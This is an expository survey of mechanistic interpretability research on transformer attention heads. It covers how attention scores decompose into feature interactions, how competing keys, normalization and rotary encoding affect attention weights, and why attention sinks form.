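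Training adjusts the matrix so that the right pair gets a large score and every other pair gets a small one. The matrix therefore comes to map the key feature onto the direction of the query feature and discard the rest. Franco and colleagues prove that its singular vectors match the two features exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the singular vectors are versions of the two features corrected for their correlations with the others.

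The result also held when the head had to detect 20 pairs at once, with 100 features in 50 dimensions. Every feature in those pairs lined up with a singular vector. This is possible only if the features are nearly at right angles to one another, and they moved into that arrangement during training. Franco and colleagues then made the spread of the features as uneven as they had measured in GPT-2. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

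Nobody knows the true features in a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested the idea indirectly. If a head attends because of a few features, and those features line up with singular vectors, then a few terms of the sum should account for the score. They applied this test to the relative score, which is one key's score minus the average score of the other keys, because a head attends to a token only if that token scores higher than the others. The relative score splits along the singular vectors in the same way, except that the average of the other keys is first subtracted from the key.

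In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, some heads help to choose "Mary" over "John" in sentences like those of Wang and colleagues. For these heads, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reach the full relative score, and the number needed fell during training. In GPT-2, the number was also small for most heads across 128 prompts. Rotating the singular vectors at random without changing the singular values removed the concentration. A few dominant singular values can't explain the concentration either, since the largest contributions often came from singular vectors with some of the smallest singular values.

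The count may be a little low, though, because it stops as soon as the chosen terms add up to at least the relative score. The terms left out may still be large if they roughly cancel or are mostly negative. The test also shows only that few directions matter, as alignment predicts, not what those directions mean. ACC++, a method for tracing circuits, builds on this decomposition.

### Contrastive covariances

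Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that a person has chosen and look for the directions that a head uses for it. For each query they take one key that matches it in that property and one that doesn't, and keep everything else the same. They multiply out each query and key into a table of products, average the tables for the matching and the non-matching keys, and subtract:

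ΔC = E[q k₊ᵀ] − E[q k₋ᵀ]

Here k₊ is the matching key, k₋ is the non-matching key, and E is an average over many samples. The singular vectors of ΔC give the directions for the property in the query and in the key, and the number of large singular values is the number of dimensions the property takes up.

The diagonal entries of ΔC add up to the average of q · k₊ minus q · k₋. Apart from the factor √d, this is the average score difference between a matching and a non-matching key, so any part of the score that is the same for both keys cancels. The method therefore explains a quantity that softmax preserves.

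Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads that they had trained to find an item by two hidden properties. It recovered the right number of dimensions for each property as long as the head had room for both. When the head didn't, it stored the two properties in overlapping directions, and the method could not separate them. In heads with enough room, exchanging both properties between two keys moved all the attention from one key to the other, while exchanging random directions moved much less.

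They then studied the open language models Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads in these models pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits or animals. Each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping these five dimensions of the keys between, say, a fruit and an animal moved much of the attention to the wrong item, but not all of it, so the heads must also use other information.

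A second experiment used prompts that put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and then ask which box holds a particular object, such as the jam. A head can find the box by its position in the order or by the identity of the object. Information about order took up two or three dimensions, and information about identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either one alone moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it.

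Because the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also split the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, which divides each score into three parts. In one example, the order part gave some of the score to box B and the identity part gave some to box A, both of which were wrong. These mistakes are hard to see in the weights because softmax turns moderately high scores into small weights. Part of each score remained unexplained. If the order and identity parts overlap, the split also depends on which is removed first, and the method works only for properties that somebody has already thought of.

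### Splitting the weight matrices

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the model's weight matrices instead of its activations. Their method expresses each matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. It trains them so that as few as possible are needed on any input. The model's output must stay nearly the same when the unneeded subcomponents are removed, even in the most damaging combinations.

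They applied it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The query and key matrices each become a sum of pieces, so the score is again a sum over pairs, with one piece from each matrix. The pieces usually span several heads in a layer, so one pair can help explain several heads at once.

In the second layer, one query piece is needed on 96.7% of tokens and one key piece on 99.8%. Together they raise the scores of recent tokens and have a weak or negative effect on the scores of tokens further back. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

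The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens, which is needed on 16% of tokens. That interaction is strongest at longer distances, so one piece of the query matrix takes part in two different behaviours.

A rarer query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is strongly active on most of them, but it usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came before. Two key pieces respond to those three words. One of them makes the head attend from "is" back to "it", sometimes to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. An active query piece alone explains nothing about a score, because it contributes only when multiplied by something in a key.

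So far the evidence comes from a very small model. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried the method on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. They gave a language model four examples on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than guessing. It succeeded 62% of the time on pieces from their own method, which ties each piece to a feature in the activations. The matrix was not from an attention layer, so this doesn't directly test the splitting of scores. But they also used their method on the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, and recovered pieces for several of its known steps.

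### Normalization

All these methods treat the score as a function of two vectors that is linear in each. In most models this is only true once the length of each vector is fixed. Before a head applies its matrices, a normalization layer rescales every residual-stream vector to a standard length. In the simplest version, with N the number of entries and |x| the length of x, the score is

sᵢⱼ = N xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / (|xᵢ| |xⱼ| √d)

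Every feature adds to the length of its vector, even if the head can't read it. Suppose the vector at "Mary" has length 10, and an earlier layer adds an unrelated feature of length 5 at a right angle to it. The new length is √125 ≈ 11.18, so every term in the score shrinks by about 11%. The score of "Mary" drops from 3 to 2.68, and its weight among the four keys drops from 0.81 to 0.76, although nothing relevant to names has changed.

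Kamath and colleagues handle this by treating the divisor as a constant for a given prompt, so the terms still add up to the score. But removing one feature from the residual stream also shortens the vector, which slightly enlarges all the remaining terms.

Changing the query's length multiplies every key's score by the same factor, which preserves their order, but changing one key's length affects only that key's score and can change the order.

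Menary, Kaski and Freitas drew attention to this problem in 2024, in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*. They prove that a head can read one kind of information, such as a token's position, without interference from other kinds only if the vectors representing each kind have a constant length and are at right angles to those representing every other kind.

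To see how far a trained model departs from this, Menary and colleagues measured vector lengths in a small transformer that does addition. Of the vectors that its heads attended to, 90% had lengths within 20% of the median. They then added random noise to the lengths of the queries and keys in one layer at a time. Among heads that put nearly all their weight on one token, 1% switched to a different token when the noise reached 11%. In two variants of the model, the same share switched at 7.5% and 5.5%. They note that they introduced this interference themselves and did not observe it arising naturally. Their results suggest that it seldom changes which token a sharply focused head selects, but it could matter when two scores are close.

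Some models normalize the queries and keys after the head's matrices have produced them. The score is then proportional to the cosine of the angle between query and key, apart from any learned scaling. Features the head can't read no longer affect the score, because the matrices have already removed them. But the features it does read still share a divisor, so strengthening one weakens the contributions of the others. Menary and colleagues prove that, in their version of this design, the different kinds of information need only be linearly independent, which is a much weaker condition than being at right angles.

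### Rotary encoding

With rotary position encoding, how strongly two features interact depends on the distance between query and key. The rotation R(j − i) comes between the query and key matrices, so the head has in effect a different QK matrix, W_Qᵀ R(j − i) W_K, for every distance. For example, with the pair of pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found for recent tokens, the same two activations raise the score at one distance and may lower it at another.

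The score of "Mary" is only partly independent of the tokens between it and the final "to". If the vectors for "Mary" and "to" stay the same, replacing a token between them leaves the score unchanged, but inserting one can change it by increasing the distance.

It is also inconvenient for singular vectors, because each distance would need its own decomposition. Franco and colleagues solve this in an appendix to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, by moving the rotation from the matrix into the vectors. In the notation used here, with Rᵢ the rotation for position i, they replace the two residual-stream vectors by

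x̃ᵢ = W_Q⁺ Rᵢ (W_Q xᵢ + b_Q)

x̃ⱼ = W_K⁺ Rⱼ (W_K xⱼ + b_K)

The matrix W_Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_Q. It turns a query back into a residual-stream vector that would produce that query, so W_Q W_Q⁺ is the identity. The same holds for W_K. Multiplying out then gives

x̃ᵢᵀ W_QK x̃ⱼ = (Rᵢ qᵢ) · (Rⱼ kⱼ) = √d sᵢⱼ

The head again has a single matrix W_QK, which needs only one decomposition, and the formula covers bias vectors as well.

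The step requires W_Q and W_K to have full rank, meaning that they use all the dimensions of the head. If either matrix barely uses some dimension, rounding errors become large. Franco and colleagues checked for this problem with the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. It was below 1,000 for every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and usually far lower.

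The rewriting is exact, but the score still depends on distance. The new vectors depend on position, so the same feature can align with one singular vector at one position and a different one at a later position.

### What earlier layers put into a key

Earlier layers limit the score's independence the most. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the key at "Sally" contains the feature "name of aunt or uncle", which the word "Sally" alone doesn't imply. Kamath and colleagues found that earlier heads attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" and copy this information across. If the first "Aunt" became "Mrs", the score of "Sally" could change even though "Sally" and the second "Aunt" stayed the same.

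Luger and colleagues found a more surprising case in a head that responds to places that don't belong together. They gave it 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other city. But in one ordinary text, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in the phrase "a real laugh".

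The QK attributions showed that the key at "a" had a feature for Zambia. The text was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and copied the feature. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they replaced it with each of 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

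The score between "Ivory" and "a" therefore depends on a third token and on how much weight the earlier head gave to "chikumbuso". The earlier head computed that weight with a softmax, so it depends on the scores of every other token that head could attend to. This competition between keys does not directly affect scores in the same head, but it affects scores in later layers through the vectors those layers read.

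A change earlier in the model can reach a score through the key, the query or both. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) separates the two routes with an exact identity, in which the queries and keys already include any rotation:

s_new − s_old = (k_new − k_old) · q_new / √d + k_old · (q_new − q_old) / √d

The study injects a change into a model's activations, then removes either the key term or the query term from the scores of selected heads and measures how much the attention pattern changes. Over the full context, removing the query term had between 0.63 and 1.63 times the effect of removing the key term, depending on the model and the set of concepts. An explanation based only on changes in the keys would have missed a large part of the effect.

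## How competing keys change what a head does

One head in the first layer of GPT-2 small helps recognize web addresses. At the token "com", it attends back to "://", which activates a feature in the head's output. If "twitter" is also present, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. The score between "com" and "://" doesn't depend on whether "twitter" is there, so an explanation based only on this pair works for most web addresses but wrongly predicts that the feature will activate for Twitter's.

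Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) report this case in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, where they try to describe every head in GPT-2 small with human-readable rules.

### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each of the model's 144 heads, with 2,048 features per head. Each output feature has a direction u. Leaving aside the autoencoder's bias, the feature is active when this sum is positive:

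z = Σⱼ aⱼ (vⱼ · u)

For the head's input they used an existing autoencoder for the residual stream, with 24,576 features. Two numbers then connect input features to an output feature. The first is the interaction strength of a query feature q and a key feature k, as in the expansion of the score into feature pairs. The second is the value effect of k, which is how much k adds to z per unit of activation if its token gets all the weight:

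I(q, k) = w_qᵀ W_QK w_k  V(k) = (W_V w_k) · u

Consider an output feature that promotes the word "English". A skip-gram rule for this feature has the form "[Canadian city] … speak → English". The rule requires two numbers to be positive, one for the head's attention from "speak" to the city and one for the effect of the city's value on "English". Elhage and colleagues gave an earlier example of a skip-gram, "keep … in mind".

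An absence rule has the form "[Montreal] … speak ↛ English". The interaction strength is high but the value effect is negative, so attending to "Montreal" makes "English" less likely. When a text contains both keys that promote an output and keys that suppress it, the result can depend on how many there are of each, which gives a counting rule. For example, the head might promote "English" if Toronto and Vancouver appear alongside Montreal, but not if Montreal appears alone.

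These definitions assume that the features that attract attention also supply the value. Friedman and colleagues point out that this assumption can be wrong. For example, a head that attends to an adjective just before the current token might get its scores from features for position and its values from features for meaning.

### Extracting the rules

There are about 604 million pairs of input features, so Friedman and colleagues first shorten the list. For each output feature, they take the 100 key features with the largest value effects, and for each of those, the 100 query features that interact with it most strongly. They then rank the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of I(q, k) and V(k), or by multiplying each interaction strength by a dummy factor of 1 and measuring, on a small amount of text, how sensitive the output feature is to that factor.

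The list predicts that the output feature is active whenever any of its pairs is present, with q at the current token and k at the same token or an earlier one. Nothing else in the text can cancel the prediction. A key feature like "twitter" is also unlikely to be on the list, because the first step keeps only the keys that promote the output most.

To test the lists, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 output features per head. For each feature, they collected the texts that activated it most strongly and an equal number of random texts that didn't activate it. They measured precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall, the share of real activations that the rules predicted. The sensitivity ranking reached higher recall with fewer pairs, but its precision was lower. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, though features in later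 layers needed more pairs and still fitted worse.

Some features need far fewer rules than others. One in the first layer is active at "then" after an earlier "If", and that pair explains most of its behaviour. Another is active in texts about cars and needs a long list of rules, with keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" and queries such as "cruise" and "accelerate".

This test barely penalizes the mistakes that competing keys cause. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that random texts seldom resemble the texts that activate a feature. Few random texts contain "://" followed by "com", and even fewer also contain "twitter", so a rule that ignores "twitter" loses almost no precision.

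### How common distractors are

A key that draws weight away from the key a head would otherwise attend to is a distractor. Friedman and colleagues searched for distractors by taking, for each output feature, the key feature k with the largest value effect and the query feature q that interacts with it most strongly. They counted another key feature k′ as a distractor if

I(q, k′) > I(q, k) and V(k′) < 0

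The paper's appendix instead describes starting from the pair with the largest product of interaction strength and value effect, which may be a different pair.

The abstract reports absence rules in over a fourth of first-layer features, and the introduction reports distractors in over a third of first-layer skip-gram features. Read literally, the first figure is a share of all features and the second is a share of only those with a skip-gram rule, so both can be true, although the paper doesn't give the underlying counts. The results section reports distractors for a majority of skip-gram features, apparently across all 12 layers, and distractors become more common in later layers.

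All three shares come from the model's parameters and count the features that could have a distractor. They are weak evidence of how often a distractor appears in a text. Of the texts that contained a feature's skip-gram pattern, between 5% and 25% also contained the distractor, and in those texts the feature was less active on average.

Texts with and without a distractor may differ in other ways, so Friedman and colleagues also ran an intervention. For features in the first layer, they took the token that most activates the distractor feature and put up to four copies of it in front of texts that contained the skip-gram pattern. The output feature's average activation fell, and more copies lowered it further.

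The first layer suits this test because no earlier head can carry information from the new token into the query or the old keys. But a token at the front shifts all the others by one position, and any extra key adds to the softmax denominator. Friedman and colleagues don't report a comparison with a neutral token. Some of the drop could therefore come from adding any token, though one chosen for its high score should take much more weight than a neutral one.

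### Dilution and opposing values

A rival key can lower an output feature in two ways. It takes weight from the keys that support the feature, an effect known as dilution, and its own value may also push against the feature. Suppose a new key gets the weight a while the query and the other keys stay fixed. All the old weights then shrink by the factor 1 − a, so

z_new = (1 − a) z_old + a v

z_new − z_old = −a z_old + a v

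Here v is what the new key would add to z if it had all the weight. The term −a z_old is the dilution, and a v is the contribution of the new key's value.

In the web address example, the value effect is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter". Suppose that "://" has a weight of 0.8, the other tokens add nothing to z, and both features have an activation of 1. Then z is 0.095. If "twitter" takes half the weight, z drops to 0.044, and dilution causes about 93% of the drop. The table repeats the calculation for rivals with other value effects, each of which takes half the weight and interacts with "com" more strongly than "://" does.

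| Value effect of the rival | z after the rival takes half the weight | Counts as a distractor? |
|---|---|---|
| +0.119 | 0.107 | No |
| +0.007 | 0.051 | No |
| 0 | 0.048 | No |
| −0.007 ("twitter") | 0.044 | Yes |
| −0.119 | −0.012 | Yes |

Friedman and colleagues' criterion covers competing keys that both take attention weight and push against the output. It leaves out keys that only dilute the output by taking weight, even though a value effect of +0.007 lowers the output nearly as much as one of −0.007. By the formula, a new key lowers the output whenever v is below z_old, even if v is not negative.

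The criterion therefore misses some features that rivals can suppress. It may also count some that rivals hardly affect. There are 24,576 candidates for k′, and the search picks q to suit k rather than the other way round, so it isn't surprising if some other key feature interacts with q more strongly. The interaction strengths also leave out the activations. They are 0.097 for "twitter" and 0.079 for "://", a difference of 0.018. If all activations were 1, "twitter" would get less than 2% more weight than "://". If they were all 10, the score difference would be 1.8, and "twitter" would get about six times as much weight. (Both figures follow the paper's formula, which leaves out the division by √d.)

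### Counting the rivals

A rival doesn't have to outscore a key to take weight from it if there are enough copies. Suppose a target has a score of s, and n identical rivals each score s − g. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(s) gives the target's weight:

a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + n exp(s − g)) = 1 / (1 + n exp(−g))

When the target's score is higher than each rival's by g = 2, its attention weight is 0.88 against one rival, 0.48 against eight and 0.07 against a hundred. The ratio of its weight to any single rival's is 7.39 in all three cases.

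Rivals usually have different scores. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves that the same formula holds if exp(−g) is replaced by its average over the rivals. The paper considers scores that depend only on how far back a token is. If the average stays about the same as the text gets longer, 1/a should grow linearly with the number of rivals. A linear fit explained 91% to 94% of the variation, depending on whether the target was one, two or three tokens back.

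A similar calculation shows how a head can compare two counts. Suppose m keys each have a value that adds v to the output at full weight, and n keys each have a value that subtracts v′ and score lower by g. If there are no other keys,

z = (m v − n exp(−g) v′) / (m + n exp(−g))

If the scores are equal and v = v′, then z is positive exactly when m is larger than n. Keys whose values contribute nothing would enlarge the denominator and shrink z without changing its sign. With two mentions of other Canadian cities and one of Montreal, z is v/3, so the feature for "English" is active. With one mention of each, z is 0.

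Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few counting rules in GPT-2 small. Their example is a feature in the first layer that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. They show five texts with high activations but don't measure how the activation changes with the count, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

### A head that averages

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give a stronger example of counting. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the parameters to be zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to trace. One task was to finish a list with "]" if it was flat and "]]" if it was nested.

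In one circuit that tracks open brackets, the query of an early head is almost zero and its keys are the same at every position. All the scores are therefore nearly equal, and each of n tokens gets a weight of about 1/n. The head's value marks every open bracket, so its output is roughly the number of open brackets divided by the number of tokens. A later head compares this average with a threshold. Because no key in the early head stands out, a list of its highest-scoring pairs would not explain what it does.

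The average is a poor measure of depth, because one open bracket among 10 tokens gives the same average as two among 20. Gao and colleagues used this to predict how the model would fail. When they put unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with "]]". When they made a nested list very long, the extra tokens lowered the average and the model closed it with "]". Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so the weakness isn't limited to models with few connections.

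### Rivals in longer texts

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured competition in five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a statement like "The secret code of the river is 4821", and at the end the model had to recall the code. Liu filled the rest of the text with either neutral material or more statements of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code.

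In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, texts of 2,048 tokens with no contradictory statement barely lowered the probability of the right code. A single contradiction cut it to about a quarter of its value in a short text, and six or more cut it to about 3%. Statements about other things, such as the secret code of a mountain, had much less effect, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the loss.

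Liu also recorded the attention weights in the eight heads that attended most to the correct statement when it was alone. When other statements of the same form filled the text, the average weight on the correct statement fell from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31, depending on the model. Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss.

Liu didn't intervene on the weights, so these results don't prove that the lost weight caused the errors. A contradictory statement also supplies a wrong code, so it probably works against the right answer both by taking attention weight and through its own value. That would fit Liu's finding that the loss grew faster than the missing weight alone would predict.

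Competing keys can also differ greatly in how much they add to the softmax denominator. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) measured score gaps between a passage containing the answer and two kinds of distracting passages, easy and hard. A token from a hard passage added about 340 times as much to the denominator as a token from an easy one. If a tenth of the distracting tokens come from hard passages, they account for about 97% of what all the distracting tokens add.

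### Reading the whole row of scores

Someone who prefers scores can reply that they contain all of this information, and that the mistake is to read one score at a time. Softmax computes a query's weights only from the row of scores for that query. If the target scores 2 and the eight other keys score 0, the target's weight is 0.48. The feature pairs of Kamath and colleagues likewise cover every score in the row, including negative terms. Scores can also be easier to work with. In texts of 128,000 tokens, many weights were too small for the computer to represent, so *The First Drop of Ink* used scores to identify the relevant heads.

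For a single prompt, a researcher with the full attention row can remove any competing key's exponential from the softmax denominator and recompute the weights to see how much that key affected them.

The claim "at 'com', this head attends to '://'" covers many prompts, each with its own attention row, so making it precise requires an assumption about the other keys. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) proves that if a target key outscores each of at most N rivals by at least g, the rivals together get at most N exp(−g) of the attention weight. Keeping their share below 1% requires a gap of about 6.7 with eight rivals and 11.5 with a thousand. A gap of 7 therefore guarantees the target over 99% of the weight against eight rivals, but could leave it with as little as 52% against a thousand.

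A key's attention weight depends on how the scores of competing keys are spread, not only on their number and average. Two competing keys with scores of 0 and 4 add 55.6 to the softmax denominator, while two with scores of 2 add only 14.8. Similarly, *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) notes that dividing the weight of a group of similar keys by the group's size corrects for repetition but doesn't suppress the highest individual scores in the group.

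Gross, Agrawal and colleagues worked out what a fully general claim about a very simple head requires in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A number's attention score barely depends on the query and rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1, so the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it.

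That rule is simple, and there are only 64 possible numbers, so one table contains every score the head can produce, apart from small effects of position. The weights still depend on the competing keys. If the numbers are 40, 30, 30 and 30, the 40 gets over 99.99% of the weight, but with 40, 39, 39 and 39, it gets only about 53%.

To prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy, Gross and colleagues had to account for every combination of competing keys. Running the model on all 16.8 million sequences gives its exact average accuracy, 99.92%. Because of the softmax function's shape, they could instead check only sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other number. If the model is right on all such sequences that can be made from a given sequence's numbers, it is right on that sequence too.

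This proof takes about four million times less computation and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%, but it still goes through every possible third number and every possible number of copies. Shorter proofs that used worst-case bounds for many competing keys at once guaranteed at most 70.2%. A proof of this kind would be much harder for a language model, which has tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, processes far longer texts and has keys that depend on earlier layers.

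Another option is to describe the whole row of weights. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, showed a language model examples of a head's attention patterns and asked it to write a Python program that predicts all the weights from the text. The program therefore has to predict weights for any set of competing keys. They scored each program by how much its predicted weights overlap with the real ones, where 100% is a perfect match. The best available program for each head scored an average of 69% in GPT-2 small and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

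A program like this predicts where a head attends without identifying the features or scores responsible. Most of the programs also weren't specific to one head. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. In GPT-2 and Llama, perplexity rose more slowly when Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs, starting with the best matches, than when they removed the same heads. In TinyLlama, replacing heads was no better than removing them until the researchers had replaced about a quarter of the heads. They suspect that most of those heads put their weight on the first token and contribute very little.

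## Attention sinks, context length and position

Many heads put most of their weight on the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that language models give this token a large weight even when it has little to do with the meaning of the text. A token that collects weight in this way is called an attention sink. It lowers every other weight by increasing the softmax denominator, but it does not change any other key's score. The number of keys and the position of the query also affect the weights through the denominator.

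### A sink as a threshold

Suppose a head can attend to only two keys, a content key with score s and a sink with score s₀. The weight on the content key is

a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(s₀)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − s₀)))

When a head attends only to a sink and one content token, the content token's weight is the sigmoid of s − s₀, where s is the content token's score and s₀ is the sink's. The weight rises from 0 to 1 as s increases and equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal, so the sink's score acts as a threshold. A content score of 3 gives a weight of 0.95 if the sink's score is 0, but 0.05 if the sink's score is 6.

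With several content keys, the log of the sum of their exponentiated scores replaces s. For "Mary", "John", "store" and "drink", it was 3.21. A sink with a score of 6 leaves those four keys with 6% of the weight in total, and "Mary" with 4.7%. "Mary" still has 7.39 times the weight of "John". The content scores alone show how the head divides its attention among the words, but how much attention the words get in total also depends on the sink's score.

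A sink's effect on the output depends on its value vector v₀. Like any added key, a sink dilutes what the other keys contribute, and when v₀ is close to zero, this is almost its only effect. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that in the median head of a GPT-2 medium replica, the vector W_O v₀ for the first token was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Such a head outputs very little when it attends only to the first token.

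The causal mask makes the threshold set by the attention sink unusually simple. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer is unaffected by the tokens that follow. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* tested this in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B with eight prompts that began with the same special token, and found no variation in that token's vector at any layer. When the first token is always the same, the sink's key k₀ is constant, and its score q · k₀ / √d changes only with the query and, under rotary encoding, with distance. Moving the query towards k₀ raises the threshold for all the other keys.

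Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that increase a head's attention to the first token and so reduce the head's output. A neuron here is a single unit in a feed-forward layer. It adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. For each neuron and head, they computed (W_Q w) · k₀, which is how much the neuron raises the first token's score. They then took the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5 and deleted its contribution from that head's input at the current token. Where the neuron had been active, the weight on the first token fell and the head's output grew. They give five more examples.

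The deletion was necessary, because (W_Q w) · k₀ ignores the other keys, whose scores the neuron may raise just as much.

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) traced which signals from earlier layers cause a head to attend to a given token. They found that some of these are control signals that produce the sink. According to their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, on sentences like those with "Mary" and "John", these control signals are on the attended token's side in GPT-2 and on the attending token's side in Gemma-2 2B. A signal on the attending side can switch a head on at one word and off at the next, as the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe do.

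The threshold also has practical uses. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes several methods that steer a trained model by intervening on its sink, including ZeroTuning, which recalibrates each head's attention to the first token without changing the model's parameters.

### Why sinks form

The usual explanation for attention sinks is that a head often has nothing useful to do, but its weights must still sum to 1, so the model learns to put the surplus weight on the first token, where it does little harm. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) gives this explanation.

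Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved a version of this for one small task. Each sequence contains a single trigger token, where the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first. It must output zero everywhere else. The task imitates the behavior of real heads, such as one in Gemma 7B that acts at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

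Ran-Milo proves that a one-layer softmax model with a small enough worst-case error must, with probability as close to 1 as desired, put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. The proof is by contradiction. If the head gives noticeable weight to an ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero, the value matrix must map that token's vector to nearly zero. But the head's average at the trigger must include the content of that same vector, which the matrix has erased. The first token has no content in this task, so its value can be zero without removing anything required for the average.

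The proof requires only that the weights' total stays above some positive constant and that adding a key never raises another key's weight. The result is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also built a model without normalization that solves the task exactly and gives the first token no weight. Trained models also had strong sinks with softmax and none without normalization.

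The theorem shows that the need to stay idle is enough to force a sink. It doesn't show that all sinks in real models serve this purpose, and some apparently don't. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied image models and found two kinds of sink with the same attention pattern. One kind has a value close to zero, so the head does nothing. The other has a value of ordinary size, which the head adds to many tokens at once.

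For the first kind, Fesser and colleagues prove that the value has to be small. If every weight on the sink is at least 1 − ε, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value is longer than V, then

|v₀| ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 5, for instance, the sink's value vector can have a length of at most 0.37. In trained image models, setting a sink's value to zero made little difference for idle sinks but disrupted broadcasting ones. Giving an idle sink an ordinary value was disruptive, as was taking attention away from it.

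Something similar may happen in models that process text, sound and video together. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's value vector as a shared bias that the head adds to the output at every token. Setting one entry of the sink's key vector to zero removed most of the attention to the sink, and the models' performance dropped.

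*What Are You Sinking?* (Ruscio et al., 2025) offers another account, in which sinks serve as reference points for a stable coordinate system that models establish very early in training. As evidence, it describes a correlation between sinks and three types of such reference frames. The two accounts are compatible, because a token that every head can rely on would suit both purposes.

Which token becomes the sink depends partly on the token's identity. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* moved the special starting token of Llama-3.2-1B to a later position, and the head that attended to it most then gave it an average weight of 0.92. The first position still got up to 0.59. When an uncommon word replaced the starting token, the first position got less than 0.05. In Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no starting token, whatever word comes first becomes the sink.

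### Context length

Softmax divides by a sum over all keys, so the same lead in score gives a key less weight in a longer text. A key that scores 5 higher than every other key has a weight of 0.60 among 100 keys and 0.015 among 10,000.

A sink's share of the attention weight also shrinks as the context grows. Suppose a sink scores 10 and every other key scores 0. A hundred other keys together get 0.5% of the weight, but 10,000 get 31%. A head that is off in a short text can therefore be partly on in a long one, even though the scores for the sink and the other keys haven't changed.

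Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, state the general result. If all scores lie between −B and B, whatever the length of the text, then every weight satisfies

exp(−2B) / n ≤ a ≤ exp(2B) / n

So every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The same holds, with different constants, for any normalized positive function of the scores that doesn't itself depend on n.

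The text length at which the upper limit on attention weights starts to matter depends on B. With scores between −5 and 5, the limit is above 1, and so rules out nothing, until the text has more than 22,000 tokens. At a million tokens it is 0.022. GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens, and at that length the limit rules out some weights only if the scores stay within about 3.5 of zero.

A model can avoid the limit if its scores grow with the length of the text. Mudarisov and colleagues mention one such design, Scalable-Softmax, which multiplies the scores by a factor proportional to log n. If that factor is c log n, a key that leads every other key by g now leads by cg log n, and each other key adds only n^(−cg) times as much to the denominator as the leading key. Together, the n other keys add about n^(1−cg) times as much as the leading key, which shrinks as the text grows if cg is greater than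 1. The drawback for an explanation is that the rescaled score depends on the number of keys.

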